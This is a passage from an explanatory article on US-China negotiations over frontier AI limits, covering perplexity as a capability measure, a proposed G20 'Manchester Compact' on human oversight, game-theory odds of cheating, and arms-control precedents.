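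The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower score. Unlike a count of chips, perplexity would reflect improvements in algorithms.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it as the measure would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting text.

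The OpenAI proposal is non-binding and addressed to labs rather than governments. If only American labs followed it, they would slow down while Chinese labs caught up. Including Chinese labs would require a way to test unreleased models, and a lab could withhold its best model from testing.

On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed using Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so both would be at the talks, but neither has to sign and G20 declarations are not legally binding. Beijing may be easier to persuade than Washington, because Xi already talks about human control in similar terms. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States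 opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Why either government might refuse

Sceptics doubt that a country short of chips would agree to limits that preserved the shortage. The Soviet Union refused a nuclear freeze in 1964 for much the same reason, and China stayed out of nuclear arms talks for years because its arsenal was so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. China also has reason to suspect that safety rules would be used as another export control. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reports. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought the US wanted talks because it feared China was gaining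 an advantage.

The United States is equally unwilling to give up its lead. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Washington could offer to loosen those rules in return for limits, but it would give up part of its advantage before knowing whether China was complying. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

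One counterargument is that a lead is worth little if nobody can control the technology. The figures in *Against racing to AGI* show how this belief changes the chances of an agreement. Suppose both countries have agreed to hold back, which is worth 3 to each, and one considers cheating. Let d be the chance that its rival notices in time and races too. On the paper's first set of figures, which favours racing, cheating is worth 4 × (1 − d) + 2 × d, or 4 − 2d, so it is better than holding back if d is below 0.5. On the second set, which allows for the danger of a catastrophe and the difficulty of keeping a lead, cheating is worth 3 − 2d, so any chance of being caught makes it worse than holding back. Governments that took the danger seriously could therefore rely on much weaker inspections.

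Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help monitor agreements and allow countries to make binding commitments. Each government would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the monitor.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached an agreement before they had nuclear parity because they feared a shared disaster. They set up a hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war. The hotline did not limit weapons, and both countries kept building missiles for almost nine years before SALT I. The new channel for AI incidents is a similar step, taken without a comparable crisis.

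Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed to the Security Council that governments start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's promises. Such a ban would not require the United States and China to have equal numbers of chips, but agreeing to it before it can be verified is risky. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run a vast secret weapons programme in laboratories that claimed to be doing civilian research.
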